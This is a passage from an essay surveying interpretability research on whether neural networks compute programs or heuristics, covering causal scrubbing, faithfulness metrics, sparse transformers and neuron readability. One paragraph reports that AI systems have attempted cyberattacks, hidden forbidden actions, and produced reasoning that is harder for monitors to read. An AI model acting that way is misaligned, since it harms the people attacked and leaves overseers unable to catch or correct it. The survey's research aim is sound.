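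The model that follows assignments did better. It was trained on chains of at most four steps, but it handled chains of up to 13 with high accuracy when the answer wasn't near the top of the program. When the answer was on line 1, the surviving first-line heuristic failed on programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, and accuracy fell sharply.

Wu and colleagues take the model's success on longer chains as evidence of a systematic mechanism, but a 13-step chain has more steps than the model has layers, so the model can't be following one link per layer. If these programs also had 16 assignments, only three lines would fall outside the chain, leaving at most four digits to choose from. The model might succeed partly by ruling out a few wrong digits.

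The Sokoban network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. With a different output stage that could handle larger boards, it solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 15 × 15, but on larger ones the plan faded before its two ends met. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved the zigzag up to 25 × 25. The original strength of the weights had therefore limited how far the procedure could go. Multiplying by a larger factor could leave the network stuck on a wrong path.

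The Bellman–Ford network was trained on graphs with at most six nodes and still worked on graphs with up to 200. However, the researchers scored it only on nodes within two steps of the source, which is as far as two layers can reach. The larger graphs therefore never required the network to repeat its step more times.

### Recurrence and written steps

Most of these limits arise because the number of layers sets the maximum number of sequential steps in one pass through a network. Shortcuts can fit more work into those steps, but only for some problems. Ordinary transformers also have separate weights in each layer, so training has to produce the same operation again in each layer where it is used, as with the heads that climb the tree.

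Writing out intermediate steps removes the fixed limit, because a language model runs all its layers again for every token and can read what it has already written. Brinkmann and colleagues' model has to output the path from the root down, so it must do most of its climbing before it writes the first node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that writes the path up from the goal, so it needs only one lookup per token, however tall the tree is.

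Transformers can learn to track state by writing it down after each event. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) examined models that do this. The models generalised well beyond their training data, and their circuit hardly changed from one step to the next. The circuit works much like the body of a loop, with the written text as its memory. Liu and colleagues also got transformers to track parity on longer sequences by training them to write out each state and to favour recent tokens.

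A network can also repeat its layers internally. Looped transformers apply the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights, as *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) explains. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each repetition goes through similar stages of computation. Taufeeque and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing a Sokoban network the first board ten times before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7%.

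Recurrence doesn't guarantee that a model can track variables over longer sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests four kinds of variable assignment: setting a value once, replacing it, updating it from its own old value, and copying or swapping variables. Models with recurrent parts, trained directly on these tasks, generalised fully to longer sequences on the first three kinds but only partly on the fourth. Transformers failed to generalise even on the first. On the fourth, they also failed at the training lengths, although Li and colleagues' transformers had learned a problem of the same kind with 100 shuffles.

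On the same benchmark, leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two kinds, but their scores on the others dropped sharply as sequences grew, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. As with the Othello network's late-game errors, the decline could come from small errors building up in a general procedure. If a step is right 99.9% of the time and any error spoils the result, 1,000 repetitions succeed only about 37% of the time. To tell an imperfect general procedure from a shortcut that only works on shorter sequences, researchers would have to check whether errors build up at a steady rate or begin suddenly at a particular length, as they did in the models that tracked shuffles.

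## How much of a network's behaviour do circuits explain?

If a program accounts for only half of what a network does, narrow rules may account for the other half. How much of the network's behaviour a proposed program explains therefore matters as much as how neat the program is. That share depends on how researchers measure it and on how much detail they include in the explanation.

### Causal scrubbing

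Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that researchers had done little to measure how well an interpretation explains a behaviour. Their method, causal scrubbing, treats an explanation as a set of permitted swaps between activations. For example, if an attention head records only whether a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, its output on one string should work just as well for any other string for which the answer is the same. The method makes such swaps at random throughout the network, replaces activations in the supposedly irrelevant parts with ones from unrelated inputs, and measures how much the loss rises.

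*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads. On texts that ended in a token after which copying is often useful, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when these two heads received an unrelated text. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this 0.053 difference that it recovers.

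The first hypothesis was close to the pseudocode for induction heads, with queries from the current token, keys from the previous-token head and values from the token to be copied. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together, and refined the hypothesis step by step:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
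| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Treat three first-layer heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

For the last refinement, the researchers noticed that three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All the copies carry the same information at that stage, so attending to them gives the same result as attending only to the current token. The researchers also tried leaving these heads and the previous-token head untouched when forming the queries and keys. That recovered 91%, but they were less satisfied with it because it involved fewer claims about what the heads do.

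Small omissions compound quickly. In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the other three scores. If this pattern held for longer procedures, an account with ten steps, each 90% right on its own, would recover only about 35%.

The refinements extend the match to several tokens and allow for the way first-layer heads transform each token, but they still describe a procedure that finds a match and copies what followed. The low first score therefore shows that the pseudocode is incomplete, not that the heads do something unrelated. But even 86% is a share of what two heads contribute on selected texts, with the rest of the model left intact, rather than a share of the model's whole behaviour.

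### Balancing brackets

*Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the method originated, also covers a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A programmer could do this by scanning the string from right to left, adding 1 for each closing bracket and subtracting 1 for each opening one. The string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. For "())(", the count falls to −1 at the first step, so the string is unbalanced even though it has two brackets of each kind.

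The researchers thought the network did nearly the same thing. On their account, a head in the first layer computes, for each position, the proportion of brackets from there to the end that are opening ones. MLP layers turn these proportions into the results of the two tests, and heads in later layers pass the results on.

The first, broad hypothesis was that two of the later heads check whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and that a third checks whether the running count ever falls below zero. This recovered 88% of the loss, measured against a baseline with randomly shuffled outputs. The score rose to 93% when the hypothesis also included the first two heads checking whether the string starts with an opening bracket. A programmer wouldn't need this check, because a string that starts with a closing bracket always fails one of the other tests.

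Adding more detailed claims about how the network computes these results lowered the score to 72%. With those swaps, the network classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 99.99% when intact, and its loss was 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance, matching the actual share of balanced strings, would have a loss of about 0.57. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, because the altered network remained very confident and confident mistakes increase the loss heavily. But the 72% score is based on loss, so it clearly isn't the share of the network's behaviour that the explanation accounts for.

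A hypothesis can score highly despite a mistake. The broad claim recovered 88% with an incomplete description of two heads, because equal numbers of brackets usually occur together with the feature those heads actually respond to. The empty claim that everything in the network matters would score 100%, because it allows no harmful swaps. A score is therefore informative only alongside a statement of how specific the hypothesis is.

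### Six circuits under statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set out three criteria for an ideal circuit, similar to the faithfulness, completeness and minimality that Wang and colleagues ask for. They turned each criterion into a strict statistical test:

- **Equivalence:** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
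- **Independence:** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on an input should reveal nothing about how well the full model did on it.
- **Minimality:** Every connection should matter more than a presumably useless one. To estimate how much a useless connection matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were in networks built to carry out a known procedure, and their results matched the ideal well. The other four came from trained transformers and were for induction, choosing between two names, comparing years, and completing a function's documentation in computer code. The induction circuit passed two of the three tests, and the documentation circuit passed the minimality test. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated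 the model.

The hand-built circuits succeeded, which shows that a network running a clean program can meet these standards. Failure is harder to interpret. A circuit that always scored slightly below the full model would fail the equivalence test, although it would be almost perfect for most purposes. A trained language model also uses the same parts for many other tasks, so removing one circuit may leave traces of a task elsewhere.

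Shi and colleagues therefore added more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones of a chosen size. They concluded that the discovered circuits were far from being random parts of the model. These tests support the claim that the circuits matter for their tasks, which is weaker than the claim that each circuit is the whole mechanism.

### The choice of ablation

To run a circuit alone, researchers must replace the connections they cut with something else. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller and colleagues examined how the choice of replacement affects faithfulness scores. The documentation page *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* cites their work for the point that scores depend on the ablation method, and adds that they also depend on the choice of prompts.

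Suppose a model scores "Mary" 4 logits above "John", with 3 logits coming from the circuit and 1 from the rest of the network. Suppose also that the rest of the network favours "Mary" by 1 logit in every sentence, whatever the right answer is. Setting its output to zero leaves a difference of 3 logits, so the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. Replacing its output with the average across sentences keeps all 4 logits, so the faithfulness is 100%.

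Now suppose the other parts add 1 logit in favour of whichever name is right. Over sentences where each name is right half the time, their contributions average zero, so replacing them with that average leaves the circuit's 3 logits, or 75%. Patching in their values from a sentence where "John" is right gives 3 − 1 = 2 logits, or 50%, even though the circuit still contributes 3.

Each method removes different information, so each measures something slightly different. A circuit with a faithfulness score of 96% therefore doesn't necessarily explain more than one with a score of 87%, unless the researchers used the same method and comparable prompts for both.

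### Proofs of accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross and colleagues, proposes a standard for explanations that doesn't use ablation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high minimum accuracy from the weights, with much less computation than checking every input. The minimum has to be high because a proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work and is uninformative. Yip and colleagues applied this standard to modular addition.

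This standard tests both parts of the program view. A proof can deal with many inputs together if one short procedure handles them all, but it has to check small groups of inputs one by one if the network uses a separate rule for each group. Wu and colleagues' proofs for networks that combine shuffles saved time by treating all pairs of shuffles alike.

But proofs must allow for the worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could move a score by 0.1. Without more information about these effects, a proof has to allow for a combined shift of 10. If their directions were random, the shift would typically be about 1. An explanation can therefore match a network's behaviour closely even when the proof guarantees nothing, as may have happened with some of Wu and colleagues' networks.

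### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation, asks for an estimate of how well a network performs instead of a guarantee. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters and treats an explanation as a "mechanistic estimate" of performance. Researchers must derive it from the network's structure, without generalising from its results on sample inputs.

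One of Hilton's two standards for judging such an estimate compares its error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because running a network that is right 95.3% of the time on 10,000 random examples typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

The other standard, surprise accounting, measures how much surprise remains, in bits. One bit is the surprise of a coin toss. The total includes the facts that researchers had to read off the weights and anything about the network's accuracy that their explanation leaves unexpected. By this standard, they fully understand the network if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

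The networks Hilton discusses take a sequence of numbers one at a time, and their task is to output the position of the second-largest. The smallest takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. Hilton's team built an ideal version by hand, which computes x₁ − x₀ in one neuron and x₀ − x₁ in the other. ReLU then sets any negative result to zero. If x₀ is 3 and x₁ is 5, the neurons output 2 and 0. The output weights turn these into logits of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly outputs the first position.

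The trained network behaves almost the same way. In each region of the input plane, it compares a multiple of x₀ with a multiple of x₁. In some regions, the two multipliers differ in a direction that can't cause a mistake. In the other two, they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network can make a mistake only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. From this, the researchers estimated an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation used about 40 bits of surprise, and they consider the network fully understood.

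Checking every region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially as a network processes more numbers. For a network with four hidden neurons, three inputs and 32 parameters, the researchers saved work by using approximate symmetries between regions. Their method was roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand the network. Their analysis also led to a handmade version that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

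### The network with 432 parameters

The next network that Hilton's team studied in depth has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers. It has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found that five neurons hold approximately the following values, shown here after the network has read 3, 9 and 7:

| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 9 |
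| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The maximum minus the latest number | 2 |
| 6 | The maximum without the second-latest number, minus the latest | 0 |
| 1 | The maximum without the third-latest number, minus the latest | 2 |

Finding the maximum with one number left out helps with this task. Among 3, 7 and 9, leaving out 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out 3 or 7 keeps it at 9. Comparing these maximums shows which number is largest and how large the second-largest is. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, and it was right 99% of the time.

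The researchers could not show that the trained network uses the whole procedure. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade version. They also had no good way to account for errors in their approximations. Hilton counts the explanation as incomplete because it lacks an adequate estimate of accuracy, and says that matching random sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

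Readers who took up the problem found more structure. One described the activity of four neurons with a formula that explained 99.2% of the variation. The formula used the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared, which are variables a programmer might also store. Another reader found that almost every ablation badly damaged accuracy, and that the network seems to represent its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. The network may therefore store sensible variables but process them in an untidy way.

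This failure is a serious warning for work on language models, many of which have billions of parameters. Hilton argues that we practically have to understand such small networks fully before we can fully understand a language model, since language models can easily do the same tasks. But we can know which procedure a network approximates without being able to calculate how accurate the network is, just as a mechanic can explain how an engine works without being able to predict how often it will stall.

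### Unexplained behaviour

The unexplained part of a network could be more of the same program, a collection of heuristics, or noise. As with the microprocessor, failing to find a program is weak evidence that there isn't one. Researchers can learn more by removing the unexplained part. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, that part was probably mostly noise. In the two-layer language model, much of it was a broader version of the same match. In GPT-2 small, parts of the model outside the original name circuit helped determine its mistakes.

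Likewise, unexplained behaviour isn't evidence for heuristics until someone shows that a set of heuristics produces it. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found did little to explain the models' errors.

### Pragmatic and ambitious research

Some researchers have stopped aiming for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on "proxy tasks". It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new tools only when those fail. The team thinks curiosity-driven research can be very effective, but recommends limiting its time and validating it on a proxy task, because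 researchers can get stuck on unproductive questions.

According to Robert Wiblin's account of an interview, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of full understanding is probably dead, and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. This is a judgment about what researchers can achieve, so networks could still be running programs too large or intricate for people to follow.

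*An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), a reply by an OpenAI researcher, argues that researchers are making progress towards simpler circuits that pass strict tests of faithfulness. The researcher thinks a mechanistic understanding is especially useful when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour. One commenter objected that no person could hold in mind all the detail a model has absorbed from the world. A more modest aim would be to be able to answer any specific question, given enough time.

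Work from late 2026 gives the ambitious side some encouragement. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But interpreting neurons is only a first step towards explaining a network. Hilton's team could interpret five neurons in the 432-parameter network and still couldn't explain its accuracy.

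Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its main focus away from a long-term plan to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe models at different levels of abstraction.

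One reason is that AI systems have attempted cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why a model acted as it did. Another is that a model's written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants better methods for inspecting a model's activations directly. These are reasons to work on urgent problems first, not evidence for or against the program view.

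### A contest between explanations

Hilton's challenge is to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as random sampling does, using the same amount of computation. A method could succeed on one network by luck, so Hilton suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the network.

Researchers could use the same set-up to compare programs with heuristics. One team would base its estimates on a short procedure, such as the one that uses maximums with one number left out, and another would use a list of separate rules. Both accounts would have to fit in the same number of bits and predict the noisy copies' accuracy and which sequences they get wrong. If the short procedure predicted better, and continued to do so on larger networks without becoming much longer, the unexplained part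 would mostly be noise around a program. If good predictions always required an account that grew almost as fast as the number of weights, there would be little reason to believe that the networks contained a short program.

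## Are the readable networks typical?

The best-documented circuits come from networks that researchers had some reason to think they could read. Most of these networks are small and learned a single task with an exact answer, and the published attribution graphs were the successful ones. These examples therefore can't show how common composed procedures are. Some researchers have responded by training networks that are easier to read, while others argue that ordinary networks were already more readable than researchers had assumed.

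### Transformers with few connections

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

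The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quote mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuit for quote marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, where a node is a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream. In the first MLP layer, a "detector" neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote mark, and a "classifier" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, so the final position attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

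When Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted Python equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

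A readable circuit can carry out a heuristic. One circuit predicts whether a Python list should end in "]" or "]]". An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones of that length. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is below the threshold even though the list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make errors on long nested lists, and their tests confirmed this. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar rule.

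The researchers looked for a more direct link by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quote mark with its signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit for colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These edits show that the dense model represents the type of quote mark in a usable form, but not that it follows the same steps as the sparse one.

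### Circuits that pruning creates

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks. Drori then tried a nonsense task, in which the correct next word after "when", a name and an action was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Removing the right parts of a network can therefore create a behaviour that the whole network doesn't have.

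Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used to find the circuit, so a circuit could succeed by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it was mostly matching the earlier name. But many of the circuits Drori found in repeated searches almost always failed on these sentences.

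Drori replaced the pruned parts with zeros rather than averages, and thinks averages might have produced more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not sparse training. They also fit a broader warning in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several kinds of analysis, including causal ones, can find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

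### Turning transformers into code

Circuit diagrams usually describe one kind of prompt at one length, whereas a program should work for inputs of any length. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language for describing what transformers do. Its "select" operation chooses which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages what they contain, so together they describe an attention head. Element-wise operations transform each position separately, as an MLP layer does. The procedure that induction heads carry out takes two lines in simplified notation:

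```
before = aggregate(select(position == current position - 1), token)
next   = aggregate(select(before == current token), token)
```

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted such programs from small transformers with ordinary designs and training. They proved that their version of RASP can express any such transformer exactly if a fixed linear operation can replace the step that rescales the residual stream. An exact translation is weak evidence of a program, because it exists whether or not training produced any simple structure. Stronger evidence is how much the translation can be shortened. The exact translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines, but three were enough after the researchers removed everything that had little effect.

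They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. An extraction succeeded if the program made exactly the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs:

| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, recovered as programs | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, recovered as programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
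| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

One of the programs tracks brackets nested up to four deep. Like the sparse Python model, it averages over the text so far, but it also uses the share of the text taken up by a marker that occurs once, at the start. If the text so far is the marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, their shares are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The difference between the bracket shares is 2/5, which is twice the marker's share, so the depth is 2. The comparison still works in a longer text because every count is divided by the same length. Two networks can therefore collect nearly the same information, with one using it in an exact procedure and the other in a rule that fails on long lists.

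These results support the program view for small networks, because Huang and colleagues expected to recover programs only from networks that handled longer inputs. But a failed extraction doesn't show that a network has no program. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for those nested up to 3 deep, even though a program for depth 3 is no more complicated, because that network didn't meet the rescaling condition. Networks that handle longer inputs also tend to meet this condition, which may exaggerate the difference between them and other networks.

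A single line of a short program can also stand for a complex operation. The sorting program contains an element-wise operation that the researchers couldn't replace with a standard one, so they described it from sample inputs. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it may contain simple programs for particular tasks.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) changed the network to make code easier to extract. Their Discrete Transformer stores separate numbers instead of a vector of mixed features. Training gradually forces each attention head to copy a number from a single position, and each small MLP usually receives only two numbers. The researchers then fit a formula to each MLP and assemble the results into Python code. For the parity of the last two bits, x and y, the code simplifies to x + y − 2xy.

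The extracted programs were completely accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their accuracy was 98% on balanced brackets and 99% on binary addition, but 67% on a task involving division by 3 and 2% on simulating motion in a magnetic field. The researchers had left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, so the benchmark favoured readable solutions.

The design also influenced which program the network learned. The network normally found the larger of two numbers by subtracting one from the other and applying ReLU. Without MLPs, it learned to find the larger number with attention and copy it. When simulating a spring, it usually calculated each position from the previous two. When the researchers hid those two, it learned an equivalent formula that used the position three steps back.

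The Discrete Transformer can learn almost nothing except programs of this form, so its successes show that training can find programs when the design requires them. Huang and colleagues' results are better evidence about ordinary transformers, because nothing in the training of their networks favoured readable code.

### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Superposition was the main reason to doubt that researchers could read ordinary language models in this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out why a network's neurons might not match clean features of its input. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, researchers can hope to read an algorithm by following the connections between neurons if each neuron stands for a simple concept. But if a neuron is best described by a list of unrelated concepts, they first have to convert the network's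 activity into another form.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to learn features from a network's activations, and many researchers turned from neurons to learned features. But learned features can distort how the parts of a network combine. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs. Attribution graphs built on transcoders, such as those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, may therefore hide some of the multi-step structure we would expect if networks compute programs.

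### The case for reading neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should be followed by "have", not "has". They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between singular and plural sentences by its estimated effect on the output. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between verb forms almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated that preference.

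Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than sparse autoencoders because they used the MLP layer's output, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller, and a better scoring method closed the remaining gap.

Cammarata made a broader case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

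Engineers had introduced the new design's improvements to help deep layers learn, not to make them readable, so the retrained network may be closer to modern networks than the original is. The new design may still have created this readability rather than revealed it. Cammarata also reinterpreted the example that introduced superposition, in which InceptionV1 spreads a car feature over dog neurons. No later neuron recovers the car from that combination, so Cammarata no longer thinks the network was storing it there.

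In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. In preliminary checks, about 90% of these sides had one main role, 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many roles that seemed unrelated had a common origin. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself". The percentages depend on the cutoff below which researchers ignore an activation, and on what they count as one role.

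At Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that divides its MLP layers into groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each token to only a few experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the loss by just 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others.

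AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron detects. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what the neurons do when they are most active.

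Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about the writer of the Bible's fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to have two unrelated roles if we look only at what activates it, but its output shows a single role. The researchers also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

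In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested whether this knowledge is useful. Neurons chosen by their roles steered models about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons a token needs

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. For *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if their loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons per token rose, because the larger models had so many more:

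| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers mean that a complete explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron has a clear role. They don't show that any neuron is unreadable, because a larger model may use more knowledge to predict each word.

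Goodfire's test also left out one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. The experts' neurons may also look selective partly because each expert receives only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. No one has run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

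Other objections concern the choice of inputs and networks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Such inputs matter to the view that networks compute programs, because a program should also work on unfamiliar cases. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than the directions in which activity varied most. Readable neurons may therefore be more common in some designs than in others.

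### Readable parts and their connections

Showing that a network computes a program requires explaining how its neurons work together, as well as what each one does. Supporters of the heuristics view can therefore accept all of the evidence for readable neurons. For example, Nikankin and colleagues matched most of a model's important arithmetic neurons to simple rules and concluded that the model used a bag of heuristics.

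However, readable neurons weaken Furman's comparison with the microprocessor. If most neurons turn out to have clear roles, unlike the chip's transistors, it is harder to explain a failure to find a program by saying that researchers studied the wrong unit.

The connections are much less clear than the neurons. In the study of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to recover just over 80% of the model's preference. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

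Part of the difficulty may come from the residual stream, which all the layers share. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that networks have much more need to compress features in the stream than in their neurons, and that superposition in both would cause too much noise. If so, the neurons could be free of superposition while the features passed between them overlap.

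An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how this would affect circuits. In the two-dimensional network that stores three features as arrows 120 degrees apart, a neuron that writes along one arrow has a connection of strength −½ to a later neuron that reads along another. Going by the weights alone, the first neuron inhibits the second, even if no text ever activates both. Researchers call such connections interference weights, and anyone reading a program from the weights has to tell them apart from the connections that matter.

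Weight-sparse training avoids this problem by removing most connections. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this is a very straightforward way to rule out interference weights, but it makes models very expensive to train. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. So far, the evidence for readable connections comes mainly from networks trained to have few connections.

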